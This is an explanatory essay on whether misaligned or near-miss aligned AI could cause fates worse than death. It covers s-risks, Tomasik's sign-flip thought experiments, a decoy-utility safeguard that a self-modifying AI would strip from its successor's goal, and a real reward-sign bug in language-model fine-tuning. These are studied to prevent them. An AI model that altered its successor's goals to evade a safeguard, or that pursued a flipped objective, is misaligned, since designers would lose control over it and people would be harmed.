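# Whether misaligned AI could bring outcomes worse than death

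## The claim and the terms it uses

Misaligned AI is artificial intelligence whose goals differ from what its makers, or the people it affects, would want. Most writing about its dangers concerns human extinction caused by a system far more capable than people that pursues a goal they did not intend. A smaller literature covers whether some systems might cause something worse. An AI with a distorted concern for people, or one that faithfully serves cruel people, might keep its victims alive under lasting punishment, confinement or forced work. Their condition is a state worse than death if they would, on reflection, judge it worse than not living on.

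Extinction is the natural result of an AI's indifference to people. Nate Soares, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if such systems do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". In an early example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The goal does not refer to that person, so it gives the machine no reason to keep them alive or make them suffer. A goal that refers to people could give it such a reason. A system that valued human survival but not human freedom might lock people up to protect them, and one that had absorbed the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer might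 want people kept alive so that it could punish them.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that misaligned AI could bring outcomes worse than death rests on five premises:

1. Some lives are worse than death for the people who live them.
2. A misaligned AI might keep people alive.
3. The life it gave them could be that bad, and could last.
4. Human values, copied into an AI or obeyed by one, could make it so on purpose.
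5. The chance of this is large enough to matter.

The sections below test each premise separately, though some matter more than others. If an AI would have no reason to keep people alive, the argument ends in extinction, like most other arguments about AI risk. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a 2017 article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a reason to think an AI would have none. It argues that most simple goals imply rearranging the universe in a way that merely kills people, and that only a goal that picks out particular very bad outcomes leads to anything worse. Developers, however, want systems that understand human wishes, not systems with simple goals. A near miss, an attempt at alignment that comes close but fails in the wrong way, could produce an AI whose goal still involves people.

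The argument could hold without deliberate cruelty, since an AI might give people terrible lives through neglect or because confining them served some other goal. Writers differ over how much cruelty matters. In *S-risks*, a talk on behalf of the Foundational Research Institute, a group that worked to reduce future suffering, Daniel (2017) thinks it very unlikely that anyone will build an AI whose final goal is to create suffering. He expects most of the danger to come from accidents and from conflicts between agents. His colleagues Sotala and Gloor (2017) give malice a larger role in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. They point to the widespread wish to see criminals suffer, and observe that advanced technology could let a society keep offenders alive and punish them indefinitely. Survey answers about eternal punishment are relevant to how many people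 would want this. The two views are compatible, because Daniel is talking about suffering on a cosmic scale. Cruelty could account for a tiny part of that total and still be the most likely reason anyone would keep a particular person alive and miserable.

Whether a risk is "large enough to matter" depends on the decision. A risk can be large enough to justify research but much too small and uncertain to guide anyone's private life. Daniel insists that the worry is not a version of Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that hell is so bad that even a minute chance of it should govern one's conduct. He reasons that people have independent grounds to expect the two technologies behind the worry, superintelligent AI and artificial sentience, whereas Pascal's hell came from one arbitrarily chosen scripture. That is a fair answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it does not establish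 how likely the outcome is, and existing estimates need separate scrutiny.

### Aligned with whom

The word "aligned" describes an AI's relation to a second party. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, the researcher Paul Christiano said that an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do. His essay *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* defines alignment as a relation between an AI and its operator, and compares the AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what the employer wants. The essay treats working out what is right as a separate problem. An *intent-aligned AI* therefore tries to do what the person or group controlling it wants, whatever that is.

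Suppose a head of prisons wants sentences that never end, and an AI carries out those orders exactly. The AI is intent-aligned with the official but misaligned with the prisoners, who don't want such sentences. Much of the case for fates worse than death depends on this difference, because better technical control over AI prevents such fates when they would come from the AI's own distorted goals, but not when the controller wants them.

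An *indifferent AI* is a misaligned AI whose goals do not refer to people. Christiano uses the stock example of a system whose goal is to have many paperclips in the long run. Such a system would kill people for the space and materials they use.

A *digital mind* is a mind that runs on a computer, which could include a copy of a human mind. Daniel's example comes from the television series *Black Mirror*. An uploaded woman refuses to run her owner's smart home, so an operator speeds up her time, and she spends many months alone while he waits a few seconds. Daniel calls it virtually certain that this story will not happen. Whether a digital mind could be conscious is disputed, though he holds that most current views in the philosophy of mind allow it in principle. If digital minds can suffer, it becomes easier to create very many bad lives and make them very long, because software need not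 age and its owner can copy it or change its speed. If they cannot suffer, only biological people and animals are at risk, and an AI would have to work to keep them alive.

*Value lock-in* is a state in which one set of values governs the future and nobody can change it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, describe it as freezing today's moral and political views before humanity has had time to develop them. This could make harmful views permanent. Sotala and Gloor recall that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams, which they thought more important to prevent than the pain. Later generations dropped the objection, but they could not have done so under a lasting authority committed to Victorian values. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013),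 suggests that ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation might make a regime impossible to overthrow.

### One person's fate and astronomical totals

Three terms describe disasters on the scale of a world. An *extinction risk* is a risk that humanity dies out. Sotala and Gloor define an *s-risk*, short for suffering risk, as a risk of severe suffering "on an astronomical scale", vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. A *hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky's term, is a risk of an AI whose effects are worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An s-risk is defined by the total amount of suffering, not by a comparison with everyone dying quickly.

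A future can count as an s-risk even if most lives in it go well. Daniel imagines a universe in which suffering fills one quarter and happiness fills the rest. It contains an astronomical amount of suffering, yet someone who thinks the happiness outweighs it might say that humanity has reached its full potential. The suffering of each victim need not be unprecedented either. Daniel puts its severity at roughly that of factory farming, with far more victims. The victims might all be beings that do not exist yet. One of his examples is a first generation of sentient AI systems that cannot communicate in language, and that people cause to suffer without noticing.

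| Outcome | Does anyone alive today suffer lastingly? | S-risk? | Hyperexistential risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An indifferent AI kills everyone quickly and makes paperclips | No, they die | No | No, this is the point of comparison |
| An indifferent AI kills everyone quickly, then runs vast numbers of worker programs that can suffer | No, they die and the programs suffer | Yes | Yes |
| One uploaded person spends years in isolation while the world carries on | Yes, one person | No | No |
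| An AI keeps everyone now living in lasting misery | Yes, everyone | Only if the total becomes astronomical | Yes |

Daniel gives the worker programs as an example of how a paperclip maker might cause an s-risk. Pain could guide the programs' behaviour much as it teaches people not to touch a hot plate. He also says that the *Black Mirror* story is not an s-risk. The case in which everyone now living is kept in misery is harder to classify because it depends on how long the misery lasts. One ordinary lifetime of it might not vastly exceed all the suffering of the past, but many thousands of years might.

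Arguments about total suffering or happiness are therefore little guide to what will happen to individuals. A paperclip maker might run sentient worker programs, which is a reason to fear an s-risk but not a reason to expect it to keep any human alive. Sotala and Gloor report a more reassuring argument by the researcher Carl Shulman about civilisations that spend some of their resources on producing pleasure or suffering as efficiently as physics allows. If the two take the same resources to produce, even a weak bias towards benevolence could leave more happiness than suffering overall. That is some comfort about the universe as a whole, but it hardly bears on what might happen to a given person in the hands of a given AI.

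### From an empty column to a question about AI

Researchers studying global risks came to consider outcomes worse than extinction in stages. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). Scope could be personal, local or global, and intensity could be endurable or terminal. He called risks that were both global and terminal "existential risks". He counted as terminal not just death but also outcomes such as a lifetime prison sentence, permanent severe brain injury and permanent enslavement. His scheme therefore put a ruined life at the same level of intensity as death, and had no way to rank one as worse than the other.

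Bostrom's 2013 paper expanded the grid. Severity now rose from imperceptible (the loss of one hair) through endurable (a stolen car) and crushing (a fatal car crash) to "hellish", which he put in brackets and gave no example for. In a note, he explained that on some theories of value certain states, such as horrible incurable diseases, are much worse than death, so one could in principle extend the scale. He added that the article would not explore this possibility.

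Sotala and Gloor's version of the grid has entries in the hellish column, including a "global hellscape" at global scope. They argued that earlier work on superintelligence had mostly treated a future without value as the worst case. In that work, either an indifferent AI kills everyone, or some form of humanity survives under an AI whose values all people today would find worthless. In Sotala and Gloor's simplified calculus, a predominantly happy life counts as +1, a life that never exists as 0, and a predominantly unhappy life as −1. A future in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones therefore has a negative total, which is worse than the zero of an empty world.

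The sum is crude, since it gives every unhappy life the same weight and assumes that one can add lives together at all. But the paper does not depend on it entirely. Views based on rights, for instance, also condemn putting a mind through enormous suffering with no means of escape. Sotala and Gloor go on to distinguish three outcomes:

- In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, a fraction of the population at some time suffers so much that the total overwhelms all the suffering in Earth's history.
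- In a *net suffering outcome*, more people at some time lead predominantly unhappy lives than happy ones.
- In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, that is true of all the people who will ever live.

A superintelligence that gained sole control of the world could prevent or cause almost any of these outcomes. The paper describes three ways it might cause them. It might build worker programs that feel pain, which the paper calls suffering subroutines. It might run simulations of conscious beings for research or as a threat to others, which Bostrom had named mind crime. Or its goal might mostly match human values but contain a flaw that drastically changes the result. This third case, flawed realisation, bears most directly on people now living, because the goal concerns them.

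Sotala and Gloor claim that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in both probability and severity. They support the claim about probability with plausible routes and historical parallels but give no estimate. In a later Future of Life Institute interview, *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*, Sotala said that some people at his institute thought extreme suffering might be even more probable than extinction, though he added that this depends on many assumptions. The paper also reports a counterargument by Ben West that people are "not evil, just lazy". He argues that they tolerate cruelty when it is the most efficient way to get what they want, and may abandon it when technology offers a more efficient one. This argument works well for factory farming, where suffering is a by-product of making meat, but less well for punishment, where suffering is the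 purpose and a more efficient method would not remove it.

The subject has received little attention. Grey and Segerie's textbook chapter, which runs from present-day harms to existential threats, covers s-risks in a short note marked optional. In 2026, *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* argued that policymakers have largely overlooked large-scale suffering, and divided the danger into human misuse of AI, uncontrolled misaligned AI, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. Its scenarios include state repression and punishment, the exploitation of humans as resources, suffering inflicted to secure compliance, and locking in the status quo. *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance*, also from 2026, makes a similar complaint about the field's priorities. Both texts are advocacy, but the optional note in a general textbook suggests that they describe the field accurately. Neglect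 alone is not evidence of how likely the danger is, since a field may overlook a danger because it is remote or because it is unpleasant to think about.

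## When living on is worse than dying

The first premise is that some lives are worse than death for the people who live them. Testing it means comparing two possible worlds, one where a person dies now and one where the same person lives on. Bergström (2014) explains a definition by the philosopher Fred Feldman that makes this comparison exact. A world's value for a person is everything in it that is good for them minus everything that is bad for them. Both worlds share the same past, so subtracting the value of the first from the value of the second leaves the value of the rest of the person's life. If that value is negative, living on is worse than dying.

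For people already alive, whether living on is worse than dying depends on the years ahead. If each good year counts as +1 and each bad year as −1, a woman who has had fifty good years and faces ten bad ones has a lifetime total of +40, far better than never having been born, but her remaining years total −10. A man with a wretched past and a few pleasant years ahead might have a negative lifetime total, yet he would lose something good by dying now. Sotala and Gloor's simple sum of happy and unhappy lives counts whole lives, not just the years ahead. Those years include any recovery, so a dreadful year followed by decent decades is not a fate worse than death.

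This way of counting follows from the deprivation account of death. Nagel (1970) argued in *Death* that dying is bad because of "the desirability of what it removes", not because being dead is unpleasant in itself. On this account, if the life ahead would be bad on balance, death removes nothing desirable overall. But Nagel also thought that experience itself has positive value, in addition to the value of the good and bad things in it. On his view, a life is worse than death only if the bad things in it outweigh the good by more than the value of experience itself.

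People can also misjudge their own futures, so the definition of a state worse than death refers to what someone would conclude on reflection. A judgment made in acute distress, or by someone who has only imagined the condition, is not conclusive.

### Measuring below zero

Health economists put numbers on such judgements to compare treatments that lengthen life with those that improve it. On their scale, a year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. They describe illness with a questionnaire called EQ-5D, which grades five aspects of health, including mobility and pain. The newer version has five grades for each aspect, which gives 3,125 possible health states.

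The usual method is time trade-off. An interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a given state, and someone who answers seven has valued the state at 7/10, or 0.7. The question stops working for a person who would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the state, because there are no more years to give up. Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, tested a follow-up question for such cases, called lead-time trade-off. The person now compares ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state with a shorter life of x healthy years. If the two are equally good, and v is the value of a year in the state, then:

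x = 10 + 10v, so v = (x − 10)/10

Someone who settles on x = 5 would give up five healthy years to avoid ten in the state, so the state has a value of −0.5.

The lowest possible answer is x = 0, which gives −1, because the method gives the person only ten healthy years to trade against ten bad ones. If the bad period lasts five years instead, the formula becomes (x − 10)/5 and the floor drops to −2. An earlier study in four countries used this version, and nine respondents (11%) put one very severe state below −1. When Janssen and colleagues used the ten-year version with 121 people in Rotterdam, the same state averaged −0.104, with clusters of answers at 0 and at −1. Some of those at −1 might have gone much lower if the method had allowed it. The method also assumes that a year in the state has the same value however many such years there are, so it cannot be used to estimate how bad a condition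 would become after half a century.

The share of health states rated worse than dead depends heavily on the method used. In the older British figures, more than a third of the possible states score below zero, meaning worse than dead. In *Valuing health-related quality of life*, Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017) used the newer questionnaire with members of the English public and found that only 5.1% did. The share also depends on the circumstances people imagine. In *Does context matter*, a survey experiment in three countries, it rose from 12.2% to 24.6% in the United Kingdom and from 5.3% to 14.7% in Ireland when people imagined having three months to live and limited support.

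### Dreading a condition and living with it

Most people who answer such surveys are healthy. Emily Rubin, a hospital physician, and her colleagues asked seriously ill people a simpler question. They interviewed 180 inpatients between July 2015 and March 2016, as she recounts in *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death*, a post for CHIBE, a health economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The patients were 60 or older and had advanced cancer, heart failure or severe lung disease, according to The Penn Gazette. They rated various conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death".

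HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients* reports that 68.9% of the patients rated incontinence as equal to or worse than death, 67.2% said the same of relying on a breathing machine, and 53.9% said the same of needing round-the-clock care. More than 70% rated life in a wheelchair somewhat or much better than death.

Rubin herself warns against taking the answers literally. People asked about a single impairment tend to focus on it and forget the rest of life, and most of the patients had no experience of the conditions they were rating. *States Worse Than Death* (2016), a critical post on the disability blog Bad Cripple, points out that none of the patients had any limits on life-sustaining treatment in their medical records. This suggests that they could sincerely rate a condition worse than death without having decided to refuse treatment. Similarly, *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining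 Treatments to Patients* argues that people who call permanent loss of mental capacities worse than death may not mean that they would refuse treatment.

Some of these fears concern other people. A podcast by SAGE Palliative Medicine (2022) discussed a study of 29 seriously ill older adults. The most common features of states they considered as bad as death or worse were being a burden to loved ones and being unable to keep up human connections. In *It Is Better For Me To Die Than To Be Disgraced*, Essel, Akweongo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 28 people in Ghana, who mentioned immobility, distress, pain and the cost to their families. Someone held captive by an AI would not leave relatives with medical bills, but might well lose human company.

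People who live with dreaded conditions often rate them much higher than outsiders do. Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018), in *People in states worse than dead*, surveyed Swedes aged 65 and over and found 115 whose health scored below zero on the older British figures. About 45% of them said they were happy or fairly happy, and fewer than 15% were very dissatisfied with life. Locked-in syndrome, which leaves a conscious person almost completely paralysed, is a harder test. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports a survey of 65 such patients in which 72% said they were happy and 7% wished for euthanasia, although 58% would not have wanted resuscitation if their heart stopped. In another group of 39 patients, surveyed twice six years apart, nearly three quarters reported a stable or better quality of life.

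These surveys miss people who died or could not answer, so they probably make the conditions look somewhat better than they are. Adaptation also has limits. In an older study, more than half of the 153 disabled people interviewed rated their quality of life as good or excellent, but *The silver linings of Parkinson's disease* notes that those who were more negative often reported pain and fatigue. The larger problem with applying these findings to AI is that patients generally have carers trying to help them, while a captor that wanted people to be miserable would have no reason to let them adapt.

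### Execution or a life sentence

The closest precedent for a deliberately imposed fate is the old argument over whether execution or a life sentence is harsher. Cesare Beccaria, in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), wanted to replace execution with forced labour for life, which he called perpetual slavery. He argued that it would deter more people because long suffering makes a deeper impression on onlookers than a brief spectacle, and because some offenders face death bravely out of fanaticism, vanity or despair.

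Beccaria did not think forced labour for life was worse than death, although that sounds like a claim that it is. He conceded that the convict's miserable moments, if gathered into one, would be crueller than any other punishment. But they are spread over many years, and the convict finds "resources and consolations" that onlookers know nothing about. Beccaria thought the punishment frightened spectators more than it hurt the convict, and he considered this an advantage.

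In the House of Commons on 21 April 1868, John Stuart Mill defended the death penalty for the worst murders as more humane than hard labour for life, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Execution only hastens a death that would come anyway, he said, whereas hard labour for life shuts a man in a "living tomb", with no pleasures and nothing to hope for beyond slightly better food or slightly looser restraint. Yet he admitted that everyone regarded the life sentence as milder, and that it was "thankfully accepted" as such. He thought execution had a stronger effect on the imagination because it has a single terrifying moment and brings fear of the unknown.

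Beccaria thought lifelong servitude looked worse than it was, while Mill thought the opposite. The evidence on adaptation supports Beccaria, whose remark about hidden consolations fits the Swedish survey and the survey of locked-in patients. But Mill was describing a prison without consolations, and neither survey covers anything like that.

Parliament heard the views of the condemned mostly second-hand. Gregory, an MP who supported hanging, cited prison governors who said that only the fear of death stopped violent inmates from attacking staff. Another member guessed that a murderer would choose the death penalty over perpetual imprisonment, largely because juries were more reluctant to convict when a life was at stake. Others in the House called out "No, no!" Fear of a punishment is a poor measure of how bad it is to undergo. Mill conceded that people were grateful when their death sentences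 were commuted, which is better evidence because they had really faced execution. Their gratitude suggests that most of them at first preferred even a harsh life in prison, but it doesn't show what they thought twenty years later.

### Intensity, duration, control and escape

Beccaria and Mill were weighing how intense the suffering is, how long it lasts, how much control the person has, and whether there is a way out. Any one of these can make a fate worse.

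Captivity can be worse than death only if its days are bad enough. If an ordinary day is tolerable on balance, more such days cannot bring the total below zero. How much suffering that takes depends partly on one's theory of well-being. Someone who thinks lost freedom is a harm in itself, even when it doesn't hurt, will judge a comfortable prison to be worse than someone who thinks only feelings matter would.

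If every year of a life has the same value, the total is that value multiplied by the number of years. Ten years at −0.1 total −1, and a thousand total −100, which is why technology that could extend prison terms is a serious matter. Years at +0.1 never add up to a loss, however many there are. The value of a year can also change over time, rising as people adapt or falling as they lose friends and hope.

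Much of what Rubin's patients feared involved losing control, but locked-in patients have lost almost all control of their bodies and most of those surveyed were happy. They often keep some influence over other people, because they can express wishes that carers will try to respect. A prisoner or forced labourer may be physically healthy but have no such influence.

Having no way out matters because it removes the good years that might follow. Suppose, using invented numbers, that captivity would last twenty years at −0.2 a year, a total of −4, and that release would bring twenty years at 0.8, a total of +16. With an even chance of release, the expected value of the life ahead is −4 + 8, or +4. It falls to zero when the chance is one in four, and to −4 when there is no chance. So moderately bad captivity can be worse than death if there is no hope of release, and much worse captivity can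 still be better than death if release is likely.

Confinement or servitude is worse than death only if the person's days stay bad on balance after they have adapted as far as they can, and the prospect of something better is too small to make up for those days. This does not require extreme pain or a complete loss of control, though people with some control over their conditions would normally use it to improve them or to get out.

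### Views on which no life is worse than death

Some people reject the idea that living on can be worse than dying. In *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors*, a study of how to value EQ-5D states, 23.1% of respondents considering the health of an adult ranked even the worst state on the questionnaire above being dead. The description may have been too mild for some of them. When the researchers asked about any state at all, 53.6% could think of one so bad that they would rather die, usually a vegetative state or severe brain damage.

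Others object on principle. Charles Gilpin, the MP whose motion Mill was opposing, argued as a Christian that murderers should be spared so that they had as much time as God would allow them to make their peace with him. Time might have that value however miserable it was, and a scale based on how people feel about their health would miss it. In a debate a year later, recorded in Hansard's *Second Reading*, Gilpin said that life's strongest safeguard was its sanctity. Mill answered such arguments by saying that human feelings and the capacity to suffer deserve reverence, rather than "the mere capacity of existing".

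People often understand the sanctity of life as a rule against destroying innocent life or, in stricter versions, any life. A person can accept this rule without exception and still agree that someone's life is going terribly and has nothing good ahead. Refuting the premise that living on can be worse than dying requires a stronger claim, that no amount of suffering could outweigh the value of being alive. Nagel's idea that experience is valuable in itself would establish this only if that value were unlimited. Many religious believers hold something like the stronger claim, and no survey can prove them wrong. They could still regard lasting captivity as a grave evil and want to prevent it.

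A separate objection is that a world full of suffering is not worse than extinction, even if a person's life can be worse than death. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) describes the positions behind this disagreement. On "equivalence views", extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in dying out. The comparison then depends on what happens to individuals, and lasting misery for everyone could be worse than a quick end. On "further-loss views", the absence of humanity is an additional loss. Some writers who hold such views estimate that the Milky Way could support 10^45 people per century, most of them digital. Anyone who counts those lives as lost may consider extinction worse than almost any suffering from which humanity could recover.

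That ranking depends on humanity being able to recover. If value lock-in made the misery permanent, the happy future would be lost whether or not humanity survived, and survival would add suffering. Sotala and Gloor accordingly expect classical utilitarians to tolerate even astronomical suffering if greater happiness required it, but never a future in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones across all time. Another further-loss argument is based on moral agency instead of happiness, since human beings may be the only creatures in the universe who can act on their judgement of right and wrong. People in misery can still do that to some extent, so someone who valued moral agency above everything else could consistently prefer their survival to extinction.

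## How an almost aligned AI could do worse than an indifferent one

An indifferent AI has no reason to keep people alive, so lasting misery for them would require an AI whose goal still involves them. Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering, argues in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering that attempts at alignment could produce such an AI by mistake. Human values are a tiny part of the range of goals a machine could have, so a project that ignores them will almost certainly produce an AI with a very different goal, such as making paperclips. A project that aims for human values might produce an AI whose goals are close to them but not the same. Tomasik calls this a near miss, meaning a project that almost succeeds but does enormous harm.

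### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

Tomasik illustrates the idea with two cases. In SignFlip, the system contains a perfect description of human values, V, which gives every possible future a score. Its makers tell it to maximise V, but a cosmic ray hits the computer's memory and turns a plus into a minus, so the system maximises −V. It is as capable as before, but it now works towards the future with the lowest V score, which is by definition the worst one it can reach. A more accurate description of human values makes the result worse, because the system can identify the worst future more precisely. Tomasik points out that if campaigners had persuaded humanity to care about insects, V would cover them, and the flipped system would make insects suffer too.

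He calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with cosmic rays. He worries slightly more about human mistakes, since he remembers getting college physics problems right except for a minus sign, but sanity checks and independent teams could catch many such mistakes. He gives a real-life parallel from the 2016 US presidential campaign. An aide asked whether a security warning sent to John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, was genuine. A colleague meant to email back that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

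In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. The AI tries, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the brains it makes are abnormal. Many have severe depression, anxiety or other mental illnesses.

SignFlip is far worse for each mind because the system optimizes for the worst condition it can create. In MisconfiguredMinds the suffering is a side effect, and nothing maximizes it. But MisconfiguredMinds is easier to believe because it requires only a small mistake about what happiness is, rather than an exact reversal in an otherwise perfect machine. Nobody has a complete definition of happiness to give to a machine. Tomasik himself says only that MisconfiguredMinds is perhaps slightly more realistic, and still too simple.

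Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, calls a broader class of such failures "miserable creatures". The AI's goal specifies humanlike beings and conditions that are supposed to be good for them, but a programming mistake, a loophole or a side effect makes those conditions bad. If the goal also includes making as many of these beings as possible, the AI repeats the mistake across the universe. Gloor adds a less predictable near miss, in which the AI cares about people in the right way but has a faulty picture of the world or method of making decisions.

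Most of the victims in these cases would be new beings. A sign-flipped system would have a reason to keep existing people alive only if V depended on how their particular lives went and ranked their lasting misery below their death. The system in MisconfiguredMinds could build its minds from raw materials and might have no use for existing people. But if it were also instructed to make existing people happy, it might alter them to fit the same faulty standard.

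### The one-in-a-million calculation

Near misses can make it harmful to give an AI one's own values, even by the standard of those values. Tomasik shows this with a short calculation. Let S be the greatest amount of suffering the future could contain, and suppose that by default it would contain one millionth of S. An AI that opposes suffering and works perfectly can remove that millionth, but no more. A sign-flipped AI would create the whole of S. If p is the chance of a flip, then:

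expected suffering with the goal specified = p × S

expected suffering by default = 0.000001 × S

Specifying the goal therefore does more harm than good if the chance p is greater than one in a million. The expected suffering is ten times the default if p is one in 100,000, and a tenth of the default if p is one in ten million.

The result is so lopsided because there is far less suffering than there could be, so it can increase much more than it can decrease. The opposite holds for someone who wants more of a rare thing, because there is little of it to lose. Most futures contain few paperclips, so a paperclip maximiser that turned into a paperclip minimiser would eliminate only those few.

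The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. Tomasik chose one millionth as an illustration. If the default were a thousandth, the break-even chance would be one in a thousand. If a working AI removed only half of the default suffering, the break-even chance would be about one in two million. The calculation also assumes that suffering adds up across minds, that nothing else matters, and that no AI would maximise suffering unless someone had first given it a goal that opposes suffering. A person who also values happiness would have large benefits to weigh against the risk. Nobody can estimate the chance of a sign flip in a system that doesn't exist yet to within one in a million, so nobody can know whether a real project would be above or below the break-even point. The figure is a break-even point for total suffering across the universe, not a forecast that such an error will happen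 or an estimate of any person's odds.

Tomasik himself calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether concern for suffering does more harm than good. He suspects that it is quite positive among people who might study such problems, and that wider public concern produces more of those people. He is less sure about writing opposition to suffering explicitly into an AI's goal.

Choosing a different moral theory does not solve the problem. A sign flip, which makes an AI pursue the opposite of its intended goal, would be equally bad under a theory that counts only suffering and one that counts both suffering and happiness, because both have the same worst case. A theory that counted only happiness would avoid this danger, since a flipped system would merely prevent happiness. But it would encourage people to fill the universe with minds meant to be happy, which could go badly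 if those minds were misconfigured. A theory that counted only suffering would avoid that project.

### Does alignment research raise the risk?

If nobody did any alignment research, the result would be something like a paperclip maker, and the risk of a near miss would be about zero. The risk would also be zero if the research succeeded perfectly. In between, it rises to a peak and then falls. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve, in which a government collects no revenue at a tax rate of 0% or 100% and the most at some rate in between. A little more alignment research could raise or lower the risk, depending on which side of the peak the world is on now, and he does not claim to know which.

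Tomasik doesn't conclude that alignment research is bad, partly because the curve leaves out every other source of suffering. A paperclip maker has no inhibition against running simulated people in terrible conditions if that helps it calculate something. A near-miss AI might have absorbed enough of human values to avoid the worst of these simulations. It might also misunderstand what consciousness is and create much less of it. Even a fully aligned AI would inherit any cruelty in the people it was aligned with. Tomasik therefore thinks it unclear whether near-miss AIs carry more total risk of suffering than the alternatives, though he allows that cases close to SignFlip could be bad enough to make near-miss AIs the greater risk even if those cases were very unlikely.

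He concludes that people worried about near misses would achieve more by studying how to avoid them than by trying to increase or reduce alignment research as a whole. Gloor agrees. In its early years, his institute studied whether AI safety work was good overall for people who want to reduce suffering, but he came to think it more important to find out which parts of the work prevent the worst failures. Researchers could compare methods of giving an AI its values by how bad the outcome would be if each failed. They could also add a simpler, less ambitious backup goal that takes over if the main goal does not meet certain safety criteria. Gloor concedes that people with different values would have to agree on the criteria, and that the backup would have to start at the right moment.

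Tomasik also supports the idea with an example of a near miss among humans. Some Buddhists buy captive animals in order to set them free. Sellers have responded by trapping animals for this purpose, keeping them in appalling conditions, and often catching them again after their release. The trade exists only because some people care about animals, so good intentions can cause suffering that indifference would not. But people can notice that the trade is cruel and stop paying for it, whereas the AI cases assume a system that nobody can correct.

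### Keeping the worst outcomes out of the design

Arbital's article on hyperexistential risk turns the worry about SignFlip into the principle that an AI's design should be far from any design that would produce a fate worse than death, so that no single mistake could turn one into the other. A system that maximises V, a complete description of human values, fails this test because flipping a single sign would make it maximise −V. V ranks all possible futures, so anything that can find the best one also has the information to find the worst. A blackmailer could exploit this too, because the most effective threat against an AI that cares about V is to bring about the future that V ranks lowest.

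Engineers don't usually worry that a good design is close to a bad one. A calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very similar to one that gets −34, and engineers just try to prevent the error. The article accepts this approach for extinction, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is inevitably close in design to one that could destroy it. But it recommends keeping AI further from designs that would produce fates worse than death, which are rarer and so easier to stay away from.

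One tempting fix is to add a decoy by changing the AI's goal from V to U = V + W, where W makes a sheet of paper with a certain meaningless string of characters the worst possible thing. If the sign of U flips, the AI fills the universe with these sheets, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. A blackmailer would also threaten to make the sheets instead of threatening to hurt anyone.

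The decoy fails if the AI can design its own successor. The flipped system and the blackmailer would make the sheet only because it scores terribly under W, so without W hardly anything would ever cause one to exist. The easiest way for the AI to prevent the sheet is therefore to leave W out of its successor's goal. The successor's goal is then just V, which a single sign flip would again turn into −V. The designers could instead choose an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway, so that deleting W would not prevent it. They would then have to give W a small enough weight that the AI didn't neglect everything else to stop the event.

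The article's preferred approach is to build early AIs without a full description of human values. Such an AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved. If it learned from examples labelled by people, death and everything worse than death would get the same label, "bad". The AI would try to avoid all of these outcomes without being able to tell which was worst. If the sign of its goal were then flipped, it might seek something "bad", but the flip would not direct it to anything worse than death. This approach also rules out asking an early AI to learn all human values. The article warns that subtle errors might still recover the full ranking of outcomes.

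One drawback, which a reader points out in a comment below the article, is that such an AI would have no preference if forced to choose between extinction and something worse. Another reader objects that value is comparative. Finding out whether someone values a cheeseburger requires comparing having it with not having it, and learning that people value freedom from pain requires comparing it with pain. It is hard to see how a system could learn what people want without learning just as much about what they don't want.

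Giving all very bad outcomes the same label is a partial answer, since the system can still learn to compare acceptable outcomes but not to rank the very bad ones. This is harder to do with language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing about what people dread as well as what they hope for. Developers cannot realistically keep that information out, so they have to prevent it from becoming part of what the system pursues.

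### Flipped rewards in real models

A small version of SignFlip has already happened. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained language models to continue text in ways that people rated highly, for instance with a positive tone. The training rewarded high ratings and penalised output that strayed too far from natural language. While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model continued to write fluently.

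The instructions had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and found out only when training had finished. They called the result "maximally bad output" and suggested that any rater should be able to stop a training run, much as workers at Toyota can stop the production line.

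The bug confirms part of the argument behind SignFlip, because the flipped system produced what raters had been instructed to mark down. It also shows why a random flip is less dangerous than Tomasik's example suggests. A system with a reversed goal is dangerous only if it stays competent, and this one did so only because of a second reversal. Its output was also the "worst" only by the standard of the rating instructions, and anyone who had read it would have noticed the problem at once.

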